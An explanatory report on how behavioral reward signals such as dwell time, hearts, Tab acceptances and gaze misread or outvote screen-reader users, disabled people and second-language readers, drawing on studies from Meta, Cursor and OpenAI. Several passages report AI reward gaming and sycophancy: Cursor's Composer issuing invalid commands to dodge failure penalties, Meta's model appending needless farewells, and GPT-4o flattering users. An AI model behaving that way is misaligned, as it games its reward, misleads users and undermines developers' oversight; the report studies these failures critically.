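# Atypical Interaction Patterns and Who Is Underweighted by Behavioral Reward Signals

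## Behavior as feedback, and the people whose behavior differs

Search engines, recommender systems and AI assistants learn in part from what their users do. The companies that run them record which links people click, how long they stay on a page, which suggestions they accept and when they repeat a request. Engineers use those records to judge which results and answers worked. The method assumes that equally satisfied people behave in roughly the same way, which is often untrue for people with motor, visual or cognitive disabilities and for people reading in a second language.

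*WebinSitu* (Bigham, Cavender and colleagues, 2007) recorded blind and sighted people doing their own Google searches. After opening a page of results, blind participants took an average of 155 seconds to click one, and sighted participants took 35. An engineer who sees only those two numbers has to decide what each means. The slower searcher may have found nothing useful and worked down the list in frustration, compared several promising results, or gone to answer the door. The faster one may have spotted the right link at once, or given up and taken the top result. The blind participants used screen readers, which speak a page aloud or send it to a braille display. Listening to ten results takes longer than glancing down them, so the 155 seconds could belong to someone whose search went well.

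### Explicit and implicit feedback

A trace is the record a product keeps of what a user did, which can include clicks, pauses, scrolling, keystrokes, edits and return visits. Some of it is explicit feedback, a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as four stars for a film or a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. Far more of it is implicit feedback, behavior that has some other purpose but that engineers treat as evidence of satisfaction. Each feature of the trace they use this way is a behavioral signal. For example, a streaming service may count a song played to the end as approval, though the user was only listening to music.

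Dwell time is the time between opening a page or an answer and leaving it. A cook might spend twenty minutes on a recipe because it is useful or because they cannot follow the instructions, but a long dwell time is usually interpreted as a sign that the recipe was useful.

Reformulation means asking again in other words. If a person types "jaguar speed", gets a page about cars, and then types "how fast can a jaguar run", the second query shows that the first one failed. Designers usually interpret reformulation this way, but people also rephrase because they were unsure of their spelling, or because a good first answer gave them the word they had been missing.

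Probing means opening a link and quickly coming back. Bigham and colleagues note that evaluators of search engines often take it as a sign that the result was irrelevant.

A behavioral reward is a number that engineers compute from behavioral signals or quick reactions and then train a model to increase. For instance, an assistant's developers might add one point when a user copies an answer and subtract one when the user rephrases the question. Training then pushes the assistant toward answers that people copy and away from answers that lead them to rephrase. The reward does not depend on the user's reasons for doing either. A user who cannot easily select text with a mouse copies nothing, so even a good answer earns no point.

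Developers often use data on user behavior to train a reward model, which predicts how well users will receive an output, and then use its predictions to train a second model. Suppose a company has a million old answers, each labeled with whether the user gave a thumbs-up. It trains a reward model on them to estimate the chance that a new answer would get a thumbs-up. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever pattern linked answers to thumbs-up in the old data now shapes the answers everyone gets, including people who never pressed the button.

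### The people whose behavior differs

People with low vision may enlarge text until only a few lines fit on the display, so they scroll much more than other readers. Screen-reader users hear a page or read it by touch, in sequence, and usually navigate with the keyboard. A screen reader is one kind of assistive technology, the hardware or software through which a disabled person uses a computer. People with motor disabilities may use other kinds. Someone with little hand movement may speak commands, or press a single switch while the computer steps through the choices one at a time. Someone with a tremor may use an ordinary mouse and sometimes miss the target. Cognitive disabilities affect attention, memory, reading or decision-making, and someone who has one may reread a paragraph several times or lose track and start over. Non-native readers, who are reading in a language other than their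 first, may go slowly, look up words, or try several phrasings of a question before settling on one.

The World Health Organization estimates in its fact sheet *Disability* (2023) that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. That figure covers every kind of disability, and many of these people use a search engine the same way people without disabilities do.

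National disability statistics match the groups discussed here more closely, but still only roughly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports in *Disability and Health Data Now* that 28.7% of US adults, about 70 million people, had a functional disability in 2022. Among people aged 65 and over, the share was 43.9%. CDC's infographic *Disability Impacts All of Us* reports that 13.9% of adults have a cognitive disability, 12.2% a mobility disability and 5.5% a vision disability.

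The mobility figure is the least helpful of these for studying clicks and keystrokes, because CDC defines mobility disability as serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs. That definition includes wheelchair users with steady hands, who may type as fast as anyone, and excludes people whose hands shake but who walk without trouble. British statistics separate mobility from dexterity. *Appendix 1: respondent profile*, which the UK government published alongside a survey of people with impairments, gives comparison figures for the UK in which 48% have a mobility impairment and 25% a dexterity impairment. People could name several impairments, so many will be in both groups.

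Estimates of how many people are disabled also depend heavily on the definition used. In *The Disability and Economic Justice Chartbook*, the Center for Economic and Policy Research found that the share of US adults counted as disabled in annual government surveys ranges from under 10% to over 40%, depending on the survey, its questions and how analysts interpret the answers. The *Family Resources Survey* of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions counts only impairments that last twelve months or more. It therefore excludes someone who types with one hand for six weeks because of a broken wrist, even though that person produces the same sort of interaction data as someone the survey counts as disabled.

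Second-language readers are even harder to count. Ethnologue, a reference catalog of the world's languages, lists 1.12 billion second-language speakers of English in 2026 and 372 million first-language speakers, so about three in four English speakers learned it after another language. Estimates vary because there is no agreed standard for how much English a person must know to be counted. The PIE News, an outlet covering international education, puts the combined total of first- and additional-language speakers at roughly 2.3 billion, some 800 million more than Ethnologue does. All these figures also count speakers, but the relevant skill here is reading. The language people grow up speaking can differ from the one they read, as it does in Arabic. Ethnologue lists 335 million speakers of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but none as first-language speakers, because children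 grow up with a regional dialect and learn the standard form at school. By that count, everyone who reads standard Arabic is reading in a second language.

Reading in a second language is not a disability. WHO describes disability as the result of a health condition interacting with a person's surroundings and circumstances, and a Brazilian engineer working slowly through an English manual has no such condition. She would not be slow with the Portuguese edition. She belongs in the same discussion as a screen-reader user only because how long either of them takes, or how often they rephrase, is a poor guide to whether the product served them well.

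The groups overlap, so adding 1.3 billion to 1.12 billion would count many people twice. A blind person in Lisbon may listen to English pages through a screen reader. A stroke can affect speech, memory and the use of one hand at once. *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from the accessibility organization WebAIM, covers 1,780 people surveyed in July and August 2026, 16.9% of whom reported more than one disability. In a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 US adults, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, and many of them chose more than one type.

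There is no typical member of any group, either. In WebAIM's survey, 72.1% of self-described advanced screen-reader users look for information on a long page by jumping between its headings first, compared with 41.4% of beginners. Beginners were 2.7 times as likely as advanced users to start with the "find" command. Needs vary too. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of disability-related harms in language models, notes that two people who both identify as Deaf may want very different things from a product.

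Kim and colleagues use the social model of disability, in which disability comes from a badly designed environment rather than from the diagnosis. Unusual behavior in a trace may therefore be partly a result of the page's design. The same blind reader may move quickly through a site with clear headings and struggle on one without them. A long duration can reflect both the ordinary pace of listening and a real failure of the site, and the two cannot be separated from the duration alone.

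In WebAIM's survey of screen-reader users, only 8.2% of respondents reported none of the AI uses it listed. Six in ten use AI to get descriptions of images, and 37.1% use it to summarize web pages or documents. WebAIM did not control who answered, and most respondents rated themselves advanced users, so AI use is probably more common among them than among screen-reader users in general. Even so, the logs of AI products already contain traces from screen readers.

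### Misread, missing and outvoted

Being in the logs does not guarantee that a person's preferences count. They can fail to count in three ways.

A trace is *misread* when the product records the behavior but engineers attach the wrong meaning to it. If a rule treats any results page open for more than a minute without a click as a failed search, the 155-second searcher counts as dissatisfied, however good the results were. Misreading can also make a bad experience look like a good one. If a news app treats long reading as interest, a confusing article that a second-language reader struggles through for ten minutes earns a high score, and the app offers her more like it.

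A preference is *missing* when nothing about it reaches the training data. The thumbs-up button may have no text label, so a screen reader announces only "button" and the user moves on. An analyst may delete unusually long sessions, assuming the user had wandered off. Or a person may find the product unusable and leave for good, so later logs cover only people who could cope with it. Some harm leaves no record even when the person stays. Kim and colleagues give the example of needlessly complex text, which strains a reader with dyslexia as she reads, and argue that user reports gathered after a product's release cannot reveal such harm.

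A preference is *outvoted* when the product records it and engineers read it correctly, but a larger group's preference outweighs it. Suppose an assistant can answer requests for comparisons with a wide table or a short list, and the company tests both formats on the same 1,000 people. Of these, 970 look at the screen, and they accept the table 60% of the time and the list 50% of the time. The other 30 use screen readers, and they accept the table 20% of the time and the list 80% of the time, because a wide table is tedious to hear cell by cell. In total, the table gets 588 acceptances and the list gets 509. A model trained to increase total acceptances learns to produce tables, even though the format matters much more to the 30 screen reader users than to the other 970 people.

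Misread signals need to be interpreted better, and missing data requires another way of hearing from people. Neither remedy would have helped the 30 in the example, who needed either a separate answer or a rule that gives strong minority preferences more weight. In practice the failures also compound, because a group's influence on the pooled reward depends on both its share of the logged interactions and how well the signal separates its satisfied members from its dissatisfied ones.

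### Different traces, different service, and cause

The argument from "these users behave differently" to "these products are trained against them" involves three separate claims. They are easy to conflate, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

Disabled people and non-native readers click, type, pause and rephrase differently from the majority, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the quality of what they received. Researchers have documented this well.

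Another claim is that these users get worse service, such as less relevant results, less usable answers or more harmful advice. Researchers have partly documented this for some groups and products. A difference in behavioral traces does not by itself show it. For example, a blind searcher who takes 155 seconds to reach exactly the right page has had good service, even though the search was slow.

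The remaining claim is that training on traces causes the worse service. For disabled people and non-native readers, this is so far mostly an inference from how the training works. Worse service could have other causes. For example, an assistant might explain a chart by the colors of its lines because most of its training text was written by sighted people for sighted readers, even if its developers had never logged a click. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would have to train two versions of a system that differ only in their use of behavioral signals and compare how well each serves the group. The developer would need to know who belongs to the group. They would also need a measure of good service that does not come from the same clicks and pauses, or the results would repeat the original misreading.

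*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on search and recommendation, reserves "bias" for a systematic gap between a measurement or model and its intended target, and "fairness" for the moral or legal judgment about how a system treats people. By these definitions, dwell time is a biased measure of satisfaction if it consistently scores contented screen-reader users too low. Whether that is also unfair depends on how the product uses the score. A bias may harm nobody, and engineers sometimes introduce one deliberately to offset another.

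## How products turn user behavior into reward

Web search used behavior this way long before chatbots did. Search researchers commonly counted a click as a success if the user then spent at least 30 seconds on the page, and as a failure if the user came back sooner. With that rule, a company could label millions of results without asking users anything, then train its ranking system to move the successful pages up. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes clicks as possibly the most important signal for training search rankings. A chatbot's answer is already on the screen and few users follow the links in it, so developers have had to find other behavior to record.

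Whatever the behavior, the process usually has five steps. The product logs what the user did after seeing an output. A rule converts the log into a label, for example 1 for a click with 30 seconds of reading and 0 for everything else. Developers then either train a reward model to predict the label or use the label itself as the reward. They adjust the model that writes the outputs so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Finally, they run an A/B test, giving the new version to a random sample of users and comparing its metrics with the old version's. Much of the trouble for unusual users starts with the label, because whoever writes the rule has to decide what it means when a user does nothing.

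### A heart on one message in a thousand

Meta has published a detailed account of all five steps in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), in which Han, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to earn more heart reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response, then select a heart, and they do this on about 0.1% of its messages.

The team also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and chose hearts partly because they best predicted whether new users would stay. New users who hearted a ten-percentage-point higher share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since people who like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back. It also provides little information about an individual who never reacts.

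The labeling rule assigned 1 to a response with a heart and 0 to a response without one. The zeros include bad answers, but also good answers to people who never use reactions, who do not know about the long press, or who cannot hold a finger still long enough to make one. A user's feedback propensity is the chance that they perform the recorded action at all, whatever they think of the output. Responses to a user whose propensity is zero can still appear in the training data, but only as negative examples.

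Hearts were so rare that a reward model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". To prevent this, the team built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Collecting those 100,000 hearts at the natural rate takes about 100 million messages. Upsampling balances hearts and non-hearts, but it doesn't change who gave the hearts, so users who never give them still contribute no positive examples.

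The reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimated the chance that a user would give the latest response a heart. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so the team relied on a separate safety reward.

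Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate responses, and training favored the one that scored best. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward, which the team had trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 for the safety reward. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

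| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 responses | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The aggressive version got 28% more hearts, or 28 extra per 100,000 responses. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people already sent the most hearts.

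The last column of the table shows what went wrong. People often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to write farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the user was leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

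The repeated goodbyes were most common when the user's prompt was unclear. People who dictate through unreliable speech recognition, or who write in a language they are still learning, probably send more unclear prompts than average. If so, they would have encountered this failure more often. Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation but not by type of user, so this can't be checked from their results.

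### Why another Meta team held back

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people use the characters. The team built models to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. But it concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that pushes a model toward higher reward.

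The team gives four reasons. Users tend to save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, even a useful one, so the reward favors long answers over questions. They also give thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the reward favors flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can predict reactions well by identifying the type without assessing the quality of the answer. The reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

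The problem with ratios could apply to people as well as topics. Suppose users who write in halting English rarely press thumbs-up. A reward model can then reduce its errors by recognizing halting English and predicting a low score for any reply to it. This penalty cancels out when training only compares answers to the same prompt, because it falls equally on all of them, but it matters when scores must meet a cutoff. Nie and colleagues used predicted continuation and thumbs-up as extra scores when choosing responses to train on, and they dropped any prompt whose best response scored below a threshold. If the extra scores count toward that threshold, prompts from people who seldom react would be more likely to drop out of training.

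The ten-minute limit may also misclassify slow users. Someone who listens to a long answer and then composes a reply with a single switch could take eleven minutes, and the log would show that they did not continue.

The team's main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses, but this did not prevent failures either. A reward model trained on real user conversations scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When the team tested version 12 on live users, the amount of use among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. The model had overfit to one reward model, and the team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%.

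The characters also sometimes answered in English when people wrote to them in Hindi, and the team found that its reward model was biased toward those English answers. It collected extra comparisons and training examples to correct this, and the failure rate on a set of hard cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. A reward can therefore disadvantage a group of users even when it comes from paid annotators. The engineers could find this problem because the prompts were visibly in Hindi, but the text of a prompt doesn't show that someone took four minutes to type it with one finger.

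### Using the label directly

Some products compute reward directly from user behavior, without a reward model. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the system handles over 400 million requests a day. They explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing.

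With those numbers, if the chance that the user accepts is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore brings more reward than staying silent only when *p* is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the file. During training the model tries varied suggestions, and the update makes those that users accepted more likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version and collects reactions, which takes an hour and a half to two hours in all, then updates again.

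Suppose a programmer would welcome 40% of the suggestions but accepts only half of those, because it takes her a long time to reach the Tab key and she has often typed on by then. Her *p* is 20% and the expected reward is −0.05. If the model can recognize her situation from her code or her editing, it learns to stop offering her suggestions, though she wanted 40% of them. If it can't, her rejections lower the estimate for everyone writing similar code.

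Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps people who are distracted by bad suggestions, as long as a rejection means the suggestion was bad.

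A programmer has to press a key to accept a suggestion but can reject it by doing nothing, so the logging software needs a time limit. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method. In this reproduction, the editor reports a rejection if the user makes some other edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who listens to code through a screen reader might still be hearing a long suggestion when the time runs out. No user was misread this way in the published experiment, because the developers did not have enough real users and had an AI model grade the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. The small model they trained improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on that scale.

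Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, which makes larger changes to a program on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post does not explain how Cursor identifies a dissatisfied message, so it is unclear whether people who rephrase for other reasons are counted as dissatisfied.

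Composer also learned to exploit its reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as negative examples. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Nie and colleagues had the opposite problem, a reward that discouraged clarifying questions, and neither reward accounted for whether the user needed the question.

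Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from simulated tests. A model that games a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users notice when their work does not get done. This argument is strongest for failures that many users share. The team noticed the excess of questions because the overall rate of edits was dropping. A failure that affected one user in a hundred would hardly have changed that rate, and Cursor would also miss it in users' messages if none of those affected sent one that it recognizes as dissatisfied.

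### Reading time and gaze

Reading can give developers a signal without the user having to give a heart or press Tab. This is attractive because, by an estimate that Chang and colleagues cite, only 1–3% of users ever give a chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They tested whether a reader's mouse and eye movements reveal which of two answers the reader prefers. Other teams have trained language models on users' edits and replies, or on clicks and copying, as in a 2026 method called ImplicitRM.

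The IFLLM dataset comes from 59 paid online workers, after quality checks removed 24 of the original 83. Each worker picked a topic and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 cases, two language models answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where on the screen the worker was looking.

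The researchers used these recordings to compute how far into each answer the worker's gaze had reached, how long it stayed on each answer, and where in the text it was at different points in the session. They computed the same measures for the mouse, along with differences and ratios between the left and right answers. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice.

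The researchers treat longer reading as a sign of liking because earlier work found that people spend more time on responses they like and read more of them. The workers' choices were consistent with this. The further they read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, though the effect leveled off among those who had read very little or nearly everything. Mouse data were informative largely because long answers did not fit in their boxes. Readers had to move the pointer into a box to scroll, so its position showed which answer they were reading. With short answers, which needed no scrolling, the random forest relied much more on gaze.

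Reward models given only the text of the question and answers were correct about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze features raised this to 64%. Mouse features alone gave 63%, and gaze features alone gave 61%. The 64% is probably slightly too high, because the team picked its 50 best features using all the data, including the comparisons it then tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

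Some of these features would work well for slow readers, because someone who takes twice as long over everything still has the same ratio of time spent on the left answer to time spent on the right. The ratio misleads when a second-language reader finds one answer harder to read, because the extra time counts in that answer's favor. For a blind person who navigates by keyboard, the pointer may not move at all, and a webcam cannot show what they are listening to.

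The team then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, making the answers that readers seemed to prefer more likely and the others less likely. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on mouse-based predictions improved the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for text-based predictions and 0.11 for the workers' stated choices. The predictions, unlike the stated choices, included a level of confidence, which the training method used to give clear preferences more weight. The larger improvement therefore doesn't show that mouse movements reveal preferences better than stated choices do.

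A reward model can also use gaze without recording users. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) presents GazeReward, a method in which existing models predict from the text alone how long a reader would look at each word, and the reward model receives those predictions along with the text. At best, the method raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5% on one set of human preferences and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another. The prediction models had learned from recordings of people reading English, so the researchers removed all conversations in other languages. Because the reward reflects how a typical reader would look at the text, this method cannot misinterpret an individual's slow reading, but readers who differ from the typical one have no influence on the reward.

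### When users approve the wrong version

A live test relies on much the same user behavior as the reward whose mistakes it is meant to catch. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift worse.

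Before release, the standard evaluations and A/B tests looked good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

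It is unclear how long OpenAI had been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. OpenAI's first statement lists them among the ways it teaches its models. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the second statement to mean that OpenAI was using them as an additional reward for the first time.

User behavior can also influence a launch before any user has seen the new version. Han and colleagues had their heart-predicting model score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version reached real users. They suggest blocking any release that the model predicts will get fewer hearts, provided developers also check helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A version that screen-reader users found much easier to use would score little higher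 on this test if few of those users send hearts.

### How much of training relies on behavior

Outsiders cannot work out what share of a leading model's training relies on user behavior. The European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must disclose whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their products. The form does not require them to report how much of the training used this data, or whether it served as text to learn from or as a reward.

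OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a completed form can reveal little. OpenAI confirms that it used data from its other products and says that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. The summary also lists data generated by OpenAI's earlier models and material from vendors and experienced professionals. It gives no proportions and does not mention using clicks, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, or any other behavior as a reward.

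*GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, has graded 64 of the 80 training data summaries it found. It gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Every Anthropic and Meta summary it has graded also got a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got a C. The grades cover all kinds of training data, so they do not specifically measure openness about user behavior. The lab found no summary for another 46 models that it believes need one.

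The companies' technical accounts are more detailed, and in most of them behavior has a supporting role. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators. Even in Han and colleagues' aggressive version, hearts had a weight of 0.3 against a combined 1.0 for helpfulness and safety. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, and for *Composer 2.5*, released in May 2026, it added computer-generated tasks and written hints that target specific mistakes. Developers can also have an AI model judge the answers, which is cheaper than paying people, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the result. Cursor's Tab model is the clearest exception, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their approach unusual. They write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers.

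User behavior can still influence a model without being part of its reward. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a Cursor speaker described two loops. In the outer loop, the company uses user feedback and usage figures to decide which tests to write and which harder training tasks to build. In the inner loop, the model trains on those tasks. People who gave up on the product without complaining contribute nothing to the outer loop.

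## What screen-reader users' traces look like

To find the ingredients on a recipe page, a screen-reader user gives keyboard commands where a sighted user would glance down the page. *More than Meets the Eye* (Borodin, Bigham and colleagues, 2010) describes the common commands. The up and down arrow keys step through the page item by item, in the order of its underlying code. H jumps to the next heading, B jumps to the next button, and another command opens a list of every link on the page. On an unfamiliar page, many users go through the headings first. If they don't find what they want, they return to the top and read everything.

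Some people who were born blind and grew up with synthetic speech can follow up to 500 words a minute, roughly three times the speed of conversation. They might finish a long article before a sighted reader does, but take several minutes to find the "buy" button in an online shop.

Websites can observe little of what a screen-reader user does. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two screen-reader modes. In browse mode, pressing H moves the screen reader's own cursor, and the keystroke does not reach the page. In focus mode, the screen reader passes keystrokes on, so the user can type an H into a search box. A server can record which pages a browser requests and when. A script inside the page can also record clicks, typed text and some other events, such as the Tab key moving to the next link. Neither the server nor the script can record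 which paragraph the user is hearing.

In a 2007 study by Bigham and colleagues, 10 blind and 10 sighted people browsed as usual on their own computers for a week while a proxy server inserted a recording script into every page they opened. The script logged clicks, key presses and mouse movements across 21,244 pages, but it could not reliably detect when someone skipped ahead with a screen reader, or whether they had heard text that appeared after the page loaded. Blind participants clicked only 46 of the 822 "skip to content" links on their pages. They may have skipped with screen-reader commands instead, but the researchers had no way to check.

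### Time on the page

A long dwell time on a page is usually counted as interest, and a long wait before clicking a search result as trouble. In the 2007 study, blind participants were slower than sighted participants to choose a Google result, averaging 155 seconds. They were also slower to enter the query, taking 75 seconds compared with 35. *Should I Trust It When I Cannot See It?* (Abdolrahmani and Kuber, 2016) cites another study in which six blind people spent twice as long on search results as ten sighted people, and three times as long on the pages themselves.

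Whether blind or sighted participants averaged longer on ordinary page visits depended on which visits Bigham and colleagues counted. Among visits of up to 20 minutes, blind participants averaged 1.5 minutes and sighted participants 1.1. With all visits included, blind participants averaged 5.1 minutes and sighted participants 11.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few very long visits, perhaps to pages left open, raised the sighted average. Trimming outliers can therefore change which group appears to spend longer on a page.

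*Micro-Behavioral Analysis of Online Shopping Patterns for Blind Users* (Prakash, Kolgar Nayak and colleagues, 2026) shows how far shopping time depends on knowing a site's layout. The researchers followed 25 blind shoppers for three months. Each chose one shopping site they knew well and five they did not, from a list screened for basic accessibility, and shopped on each with an imaginary $500. To record activity that websites cannot detect, the researchers installed a keystroke logger, a screen-reader add-on and a browser extension on the participants' own computers.

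The shoppers spent an average of 3.5 minutes on familiar pages and 10.9 on unfamiliar ones. They moved through 41 page elements, such as links and headings, on familiar pages and 99 on unfamiliar ones. They looked for broadly similar products on both, so greater interest probably doesn't explain the threefold difference in time. A recommender that treated dwell time as interest would score the sites these shoppers found hardest to use as the ones they preferred. Six of the shoppers said they avoid unfamiliar sites altogether.

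The study had no sighted comparison group, and Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar pages probably slow sighted shoppers too. But the finding still matters for A/B tests, because when a shop tests a new layout, regular customers who have memorized shortcuts for the old one will slow down, even if the new layout would be quicker once learned. Depending on the metric, the shop could count their longer visits as engagement or as failure.

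### Quick returns, revisits and repeated actions

Blind participants in the 2007 study probed, or opened a link and quickly returned, 0.34 times per page, nearly three times the sighted rate of 0.12. A quick return usually counts against the result, but a screen-reader user may open a link to find out what it is. Borodin and colleagues describe people following an image link that has no text description just to hear the title of the page it leads to.

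Missing descriptions cannot explain most of the probes, though, because 98% of the links that blind participants clicked had descriptive text. Bigham and colleagues suggest that following a link may be the easiest way to check it, because exploring the surrounding text takes longer with a screen reader. Some returns must also have come from pages that were irrelevant or unusable, and the count doesn't separate these cases.

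Revisiting part of a page can look like strong interest or comparison shopping. In the shopping study, participants revisited the same elements 4.2 times on familiar pages and 12.6 times on unfamiliar ones. Commands that did not do what the user expected rose from 0.8 to 3.7 per session. When they lost their place, 17 of the 25 participants preferred to restart from the top rather than retrace their steps. The page can also cause the repetition. Borodin and colleagues found that screen readers typically started again from the beginning when a news site refreshed itself.

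Reformulation counts may mislead in the opposite direction. In another study that Abdolrahmani and Kuber summarize, visually impaired searchers submitted fewer, longer and more precise queries than sighted searchers. If an engineer counts each rephrased query as a failure, someone who puts everything into one long query will look satisfied even if the results were poor.

### Keys, pointers and scrolling

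For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie, and colleagues (2026) recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows computers, such as adding a frying pan to a shopping cart or making a chart. The blind and low-vision participants in the comparison used screen readers.

| Average per task | Sighted users | Screen-reader users |
|---|---|---|
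| Time | 92 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Key presses | 21 | 179 |
| Mouse actions, including scrolls | 52 | 0 |
| Mouse scrolls | 13.5 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 99% | 85% |

The recording software ran on the computer itself, so it captured keystrokes that a website would miss. Arrow keys and Tab made up 72% of the screen-reader users' keystrokes, many of which would look like inactivity in a website's logs.

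Scroll distance is usually treated as a measure of how much someone has read, so these users appear to have read nothing. A browser may instead scroll automatically to follow the screen reader, and a jump between headings could then look like skimming. Pointer position is usually treated as a measure of attention, so the mouse-based reward models described earlier would have had no useful input here.

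Pointer movement in a screen-reader user's trace may indicate an obstacle. Blind participants in the 2007 study made 0.43 mouse movements per page, compared with 8.92 for sighted participants. Yet they used or simulated the mouse on 26% of pages, not significantly less than the sighted group's 35%. Screen readers can move the pointer by keyboard, which Borodin and colleagues call a last resort for page elements that respond only to a mouse.

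Some of the extra time in the 2026 recordings reflects real difficulty. One task was to record part of the screen. All eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse, but none of the screen-reader users completed it, because they would have needed complex keyboard shortcuts that they didn't know. Other extra time came from caution. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues saw screen-reader users wait for the speech to finish and then repeat an action to confirm that it had worked. In a product's log, the repeat could look like a failed first attempt.

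Individuals also differed too much for a single correction to work. One screen-reader user took 64 actions and 237 seconds to look for information on a web page, while another took 77 actions and 77 seconds. Dividing every screen-reader user's time by 2.3, the average gap between the groups, would make the second person look implausibly fast.

### Pages that change

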